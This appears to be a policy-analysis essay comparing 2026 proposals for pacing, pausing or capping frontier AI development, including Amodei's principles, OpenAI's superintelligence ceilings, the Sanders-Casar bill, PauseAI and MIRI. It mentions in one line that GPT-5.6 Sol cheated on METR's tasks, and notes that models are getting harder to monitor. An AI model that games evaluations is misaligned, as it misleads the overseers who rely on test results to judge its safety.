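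A qualified government agency would set the capability thresholds and the matching requirements. Amodei suggests the AI testing body at the National Institute of Standards and Technology. Hot Air's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026), a hostile but detailed summary of the plan, notes that the agency could block any model above a threshold that lacks the required safeguards, even if the model poses no imminent risk.

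| | What the government could block | When |
|---|---|---|
| June essay | Release | Outside tests lead it to find an unacceptable risk in one of four areas |
| October draft bill | Release or use | Foreseeable, imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 casualties |
| November essay | Training, internal use and release | Unacceptable risk, or capability above a threshold without matching safeguards |

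The breach at Hugging Face shows how much the October and November versions differ. Amodei wrote in September that the breach hurt nobody and did minimal economic damage, so a government applying the October draft would have struggled to stop any of the models involved. Under the November principle, the agency could have stopped them if it had set a low enough threshold and found their safeguards inadequate.

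The fifth principle closely resembles the promise Anthropic dropped in February 2026, when it said it could not bind itself while competitors went ahead. A law would bind its American competitors too, so Anthropic's chief executive is now asking for what the company's stated reasons implied it should want. This is the best evidence for convergence on the companies' side. Parekh calls the combination of testing and thresholds "something close to a license to train". The October draft, published only six weeks earlier, is a good reason to wait and see which version the company's lobbyists support.

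### When a waiting period becomes a pause

Amodei's fourth principle is a waiting period, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, during which companies could not use a significantly more capable model to improve later ones. He compares it to the control rods that keep a nuclear reaction from running away. The agency could lengthen the wait substantially, and there would probably be narrow exceptions for safety work.

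Suppose a company needs each generation of models to build the next, takes *G* days to build one, and must wait *W* days between generations. It then progresses at *G*/(*G* + *W*) of its former speed. If *G* is 120 days, a 60-day wait would cut its speed to 67 percent, and a 90-day wait to 57 percent. If the agency raised the wait to a year, speed would fall to about 25 percent, and at ten years to about 3 percent, which is effectively a pause. The real slowdown would be smaller, because older models could keep helping with development.

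Pacing and pausing therefore differ partly in degree, and an agency with the power to lengthen the waiting period could move from one to the other without a new law. They also differ in principle, because a waiting period ends on a set date regardless of what anyone has learned, while advocates of a pause want it to last until someone has shown that continuing is safe.

### OpenAI's ceilings

A few hours after Amodei's essay came out, OpenAI published *People must remain in control of the future*, by Sam Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman. They propose that the industry limit how smart superintelligence may become relative to people, because even a perfectly aligned system "vastly beyond our understanding may also be beyond our control". The limits could rise as confidence in safety techniques increased and as people became more capable.

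Under a scaling policy, a developer with good enough safeguards may build a model of any capability. Altman and Brockman, however, accept that some capabilities could be too great even for a well-behaved system, at least for now, which brings them closer to the people who want to prohibit superintelligence.

Their other principle resembles a scaling policy applied to everyone. Developers would have to demonstrate that they had sufficient safeguards before moving past each successive threshold. Altman had gone about as far at the UN Security Council in September, arguing that companies should not train AI systems unless they could make a strong case that people would stay in control, according to The Tribune's *Human control must set limits on superintelligence, says OpenAIs Sam Altman*.

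OpenAI wants to base the thresholds on perplexity, used alongside other evaluations. Perplexity measures how badly a language model predicts text, so a lower figure is better. A model reads a passage piece by piece and gives each possible next piece a probability. If the pieces that actually follow had probabilities *p*₁ to *p*ₙ, the perplexity is

(*p*₁ × *p*₂ × … × *p*ₙ)^(−1/*n*)

A model that gave the correct piece a probability of 0.5 half the time and 0.02 the other half would have a perplexity of 10. It would be about as uncertain as somebody choosing between ten equally likely options.

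Every developer already computes something like perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, during training. Using it would therefore take little extra work, and a model cannot easily cheat on it in the way GPT-5.6 Sol cheated on METR's tasks. But UA.News reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has acknowledged that laboratories calculate it differently. One reason is that they divide text into different pieces. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well overall, but one divides it into 1,000 pieces and the other into 800. If the first has a perplexity of 10, the second has a perplexity of about 18, though neither is smarter. Negotiators could fix this by agreeing on the text and calculating the measure per character instead of per piece.

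Reinforcement learning poses a harder problem because it improves what a model can do without necessarily improving its predictions, which are what perplexity measures. A perplexity threshold would mostly detect gains from pretraining, and developers increasingly gain capability in other ways. OpenAI's other evaluations would be needed to detect those gains, and using them would revive the disputes about test scores.

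For the first threshold, OpenAI would ask whether people can still monitor the model, because models have become harder to monitor as they have grown more capable. This is an unusually concrete condition for continuing, and OpenAI might not meet it, since outside reviewers who examined its monitoring in 2026 found weaknesses.

The text does not specify where the first threshold lies or who would decide whether a developer had met the condition. It gives governments no role and sets no penalty. Altman described it as a high-level idea and added that "the details will matter a lot", according to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026). Still, OpenAI's tone has changed considerably since 2023, when it wrote in *Planning for AGI and beyond* that it was neither possible nor desirable for society to stop the development of human-level AI forever. It now says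 it would rather never build superintelligence than build it in a way that gives up human control.

### Replies from people who want a halt

In his November essay, Amodei also calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". He gives three reasons: authoritarian states must not build AI first, the benefits are great, and he believes that companies can build it safely. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz points out that the first reason appears to concern a pause that excludes China. He wants Amodei to say whether an indefinite pause would be desirable if it included all relevant parties.

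It would help negotiators to know whether Amodei would support an indefinite halt if inspections were perfect. If he would, his disagreement with MIRI is mostly about verification and trust, and better inspections could narrow it. Mowshowitz presumes that he would not, which would mean Amodei and MIRI disagree about the halt itself. Karnofsky answered a very similar question in 2023 by saying that, if it were up to him, the world would pause.

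Mowshowitz also questions Amodei's promise to stop if AI could not be built safely, because he sees no explanation of why Amodei thinks he would recognize that situation. Anthropic has not said what test result would convince it to stop, so outsiders cannot tell how close the company is to that point.

In September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar had introduced a stricter alternative, the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which would permanently ban AI that surpasses human intellectual capabilities. It would also pause advanced AI development until the United States had comprehensive federal regulations, according to Common Dreams. Sanders compared the situation to driving towards a cliff, where "you hit the brakes" rather than ease off the accelerator. On the day Amodei's essay appeared, Casar replied that blog posts are nice but laws are better.

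The bill combines a ban on superintelligence with a pause on other advanced AI. The ban is stricter than the one in the 2025 Statement, which could be lifted under certain conditions. But the pause ends when Congress passes comprehensive regulation, even if no one has shown that the next model is safe. A law based on Amodei's five principles might well qualify. On the pause, he and the bill's sponsors disagree less about the rules than about whether training should continue while Congress writes them.

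Other critics doubt that thresholds can work at all. Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the AI Futures Project argue that regulating models one by one will fail because neither scientists nor regulators can reliably determine how dangerous a model might become. They fear that companies would "continue dangerously but now with a stamp of approval". This objection also applies to Barten's treaty, whose institutes would have to make the same judgement.

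The AI Futures Project would start with the simplest measure, a temporary pause on improving frontier models, and work towards rules that are better if governments carry them out well but harder to get right. Amodei would start with the complicated rules and keep anything more drastic for later. The AI Futures Project's order suits a government that doesn't yet have a competent agency, because a blanket pause needs little judgement, while a threshold needs people who can tell when a model has crossed it.

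PauseAI's proposal has the same form as Amodei's fifth principle but sets a much lower level and a much stricter condition. An agency that could block training runs, with evaluators inside every frontier company, would provide much of the off-switch that MIRI wants, at least for American companies. MIRI could therefore reasonably support the powers Amodei proposes while disagreeing with him about when to use them. It would still want governments to track chips, which his five principles do not cover.

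### Replies from people who object to the limits

Some critics think Amodei's rules would mainly protect Anthropic. David Sacks, who advises President Trump on technology, accused the company in 2025 of pursuing regulatory capture, or using regulation to keep out competitors. *The Man Who Saw Through Anthropic Before The Rest Of The World* (Freedom Bunker, 2026) reports that in August 2026 he called a proposed federal testing body a "DMV for AI", after the American offices where drivers queue for licences, and predicted that China would win while models waited for approval.

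The most specific evidence for this charge is a complaint, reproduced by Hot Air, that sample legislation from Anthropic defined frontier models as those trained with 10²⁵ FLOP, about 1 percent of what today's leading models use. California and New York set their thresholds at 10²⁶. A low threshold would bring smaller developers under the rules, although Amodei writes that burdening them has "never been our intent". PauseAI chose the same figure and wants it to trigger far more, so a low threshold is not by itself a sign of capture. Whether it suggests capture depends on what the law requires above the threshold. Testing, for example, costs a small company more, relative to its size, than it costs Anthropic.

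Hot Air also claims that Anthropic and its allies built or funded the only organisations able to audit frontier models. Its evidence is thin, consisting largely of personal and philanthropic connections, but the worry about close ties is fair. Some evaluators have themselves asked for stricter rules on conflicts of interest. The economist Alex Tabarrok is less suspicious. According to UA.News, he thinks real industry influence on regulation builds slowly and mostly in private, while the argument about AI is taking place in public.

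Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video company, objects that Amodei explains at length how to align AI but never how to align the officials who could switch it off, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). Amodei does ask for a defined administrative process to prevent "arbitrary, secretive judgement calls". That would give some protection against a biased official, but it would also let companies delay a halt by contesting it.

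Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, has told the laboratories to police themselves without anyone's permission. Trump dismissed the September call for pacing with the words "whoever wins AI, wins". His objection matters because he would have to negotiate a treaty. The Democrats take control of Congress in January 2027, but Steven Cohen, a professor of public affairs at Columbia University, told Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, that he expects the administration to veto any AI regulation. Even if companies and campaigners agreed on the terms of a treaty, the American government could still refuse to sign it.

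### The positions on five points

| Position | Default today | Where the trigger lies | Who decides | What stops | What allows a restart |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei, November 2026 | Work continues | Capability levels an agency has yet to set | A national agency | Training or deployment of the model | Matching safety and security measures |
| OpenAI, November 2026 | Work continues to the first threshold | A series of levels, none yet specified | Not stated | Progress beyond the level | Developer demonstrates sufficient safeguards |
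| Barten's article | Work continues | Close to loss of control | AI safety institutes | Potentially unsafe training in every signatory state | Proof of very low risk |
| Sanders-Casar bill | Work stops | None needed | Congress | Advanced AI for a time, superintelligence for good | Federal regulation; nothing for superintelligence |
| PauseAI | Work stops above a cap | Levels already passed | International agency | Training above the cap | Guaranteed safety |
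| MIRI's draft | Work stops above a cap | Levels already passed | Technical body, with American and Chinese vetoes | Large runs and research towards superintelligence | A mature science of alignment and strong controls on misuse |

Amodei, OpenAI, Barten and PauseAI all propose that nobody should train a model above some level until the developer has shown that it is safe enough. They agree more than they did in 2023, when OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* covered only OpenAI and Anthropic's promise covered only Anthropic. Both companies now say that rules have to cover their competitors. Amodei also agrees with campaigners that self-regulation by large technology companies is not a complete solution, because one company that doesn't go along with the others can endanger the public.

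Barten, PauseAI, MIRI and Anthropic's chief executive also agree that public authorities should be able to stop a training run before there is a product to release. In 2023, Bengio and colleagues called for authorities to have that power. OpenAI's statement leaves it out, so on this point Anthropic's chief executive is now closer to the campaigners than to his nearest competitor.

People who support limits on superintelligence can disagree about whether to build it at all. OpenAI proposes limits on how smart superintelligence becomes relative to people, which assumes that developers will build some form of it. The signatories of the 2025 Statement want nobody to begin. Both leave the decision to society without explaining how society would make it, but a government that followed OpenAI's proposal would allow a system that the Statement would prohibit.

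People also use "pause" for different things. At OpenAI in 2026 it meant stopping certain work for days or weeks. In the Sanders-Casar bill it means stopping until Congress acts, and in MIRI's plans it could mean decades. Anthropic avoids the word. "We called for pacing, not pausing," Dianne Penn, its head of product management for research, told CNBC. The company released Claude Opus 5.5 ten days after the September essay, and its most powerful models to date on 9 November. Neither release broke a promise, since Amodei had said that progress would continue, but they show that the slowing he proposes is far from a halt.

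The two sides may differ most over what counts as "safe enough." Amodei believes companies can make the risks "very small" with the right choices. MIRI expects a superintelligence built with present methods to be fatal. Both could sign a rule requiring adequate safeguards and still disagree about whether the first model submitted for approval met it.

The positions also differ on China. Barten's treaty and MIRI's draft would both bind Beijing. Amodei's five principles describe domestic law, and he would deal with Chinese competition by blocking exports of chips and chipmaking equipment, cutting off remote access to data centres and preventing theft and distillation. He also supports safety talks with Beijing, a policy that partly conflicts with these restrictions. When he called for a slowdown in September, the Chinese state newspaper Global Times described his essay as a "Cold War playbook",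 according to Hot Air. But Beijing shares his concern about the underlying danger, and its AI safety framework warns that AI has shown a self-accelerating trend towards recursive self-improvement.

Amodei's preference for capability thresholds over limits on computing power adds a further difficulty. Capability thresholds suit a national agency, which can put its own testers inside companies, but American and Chinese officials could check each other's computing power much more easily than each other's test results. An international version of the fifth principle would probably need a limit on computing power as well, which Amodei has already considered.

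*On Restraining AI Development for the Sake of Safety*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that the hard questions are whether restraint is feasible and desirable in practice, above all between states, as the table also suggests. The author is more hopeful about domestic regulation, though still fairly pessimistic, and adds that political will might change dramatically once AI starts to transform the world.

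### What each side would have to give up

The companies' most important concession would be to accept a first threshold at the level of today's best models, so that nobody could train a stronger model without first meeting the condition. OpenAI has come close to giving the reason itself, by writing that models have become harder to monitor and that the first condition should be about monitoring. The halt would be short if OpenAI's monitoring is good; otherwise OpenAI would have to wait, along with everyone else, until its monitoring improved.

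That would reverse the default, as Soares wanted, but only at the frontier. Companies could keep selling and using existing models, and smaller developers could catch up to the limit. The leading companies would make a real sacrifice, because they would stop without any new finding of danger, and Amodei has said he considers a pause undesirable. Anthropic has nevertheless just postponed a large training run until its safeguards improve, privately applying a version of the same rule.

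Campaigners would have to do what Hubinger asked of them in 2023, which was to specify what evidence would let work resume, in enough detail for a developer to try to produce it, and to let work resume once someone did. A demand for "broad scientific consensus" would not meet this condition, and neither would a permanent ban. MIRI would have reason to refuse, because it expects commercial pressure to make governments accept weak evidence. It could protect itself by asking for a hard test, but companies would have no reason to sign if nobody could describe the test.

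With the two concessions, both sides might accept the same rule. Companies would expect to meet its condition within months, while MIRI would expect it to hold them back for many years. Karnofsky saw the same advantage in if-then rules.

Companies and campaigners would disagree again when a developer claimed to have met the condition, and the outcome would depend on who judged the claim. Amodei would let an American agency decide, which might satisfy his domestic critics if the agency were independent of the companies. But Beijing and Washington would doubt each other's approvals. A treaty would require each government to let the other see enough of its models to dispute an approval, a concession that companies and campaigners cannot make for them.
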